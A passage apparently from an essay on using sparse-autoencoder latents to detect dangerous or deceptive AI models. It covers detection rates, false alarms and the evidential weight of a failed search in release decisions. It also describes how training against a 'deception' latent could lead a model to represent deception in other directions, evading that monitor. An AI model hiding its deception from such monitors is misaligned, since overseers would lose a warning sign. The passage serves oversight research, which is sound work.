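The decision changes when d reaches 82 percent. Nanda's remark that we learn little from a failed search is true of the top row but not the bottom one. If a report omits d, the developer cannot tell which row applies. To show with 95 percent confidence that d is above 82 percent, researchers would have to find the planted problem in each of 16 test models. Even then, a naturally arising problem might be harder to find than a planted one.

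False alarms can also do harm. Suppose a latent labelled "deception" fires in every dangerous model but also in 30 percent of safe ones. With the same 10 percent starting point, a model in which it fires has only a 27 percent chance of being dangerous. Delaying its release is still right if a bad release would be 50 times as harmful as a needless delay, but wrong if it would be only twice as harmful. The developer might also respond to the alarm by training the model until the latent stops firing. If the label is right, the model may learn to represent deception in other directions, and the developer would lose a warning sign. Anthropic states that it never used latents' activity as a direct training signal for Claude Mythos Preview.

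Much of the form takes little work to complete. Calculating the FVU on the relevant prompts requires little more than running the model and the SAE on them, and researchers already know how many latents they examined. Training several more SAEs on a large model, or building 16 test models, takes far more work and could delay a release or a safety fix. The amount of checking should therefore depend on the decision. When a latent only selects transcripts for people to read, a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time, and the reviewer can see what happened by reading the transcript. When a developer cites the fact that a latent did not activate as a reason to release a model, reviewers have no transcript from which to catch a mistake. A developer who has not measured the chance of missing a real problem should make that decision as if nobody had run the search.
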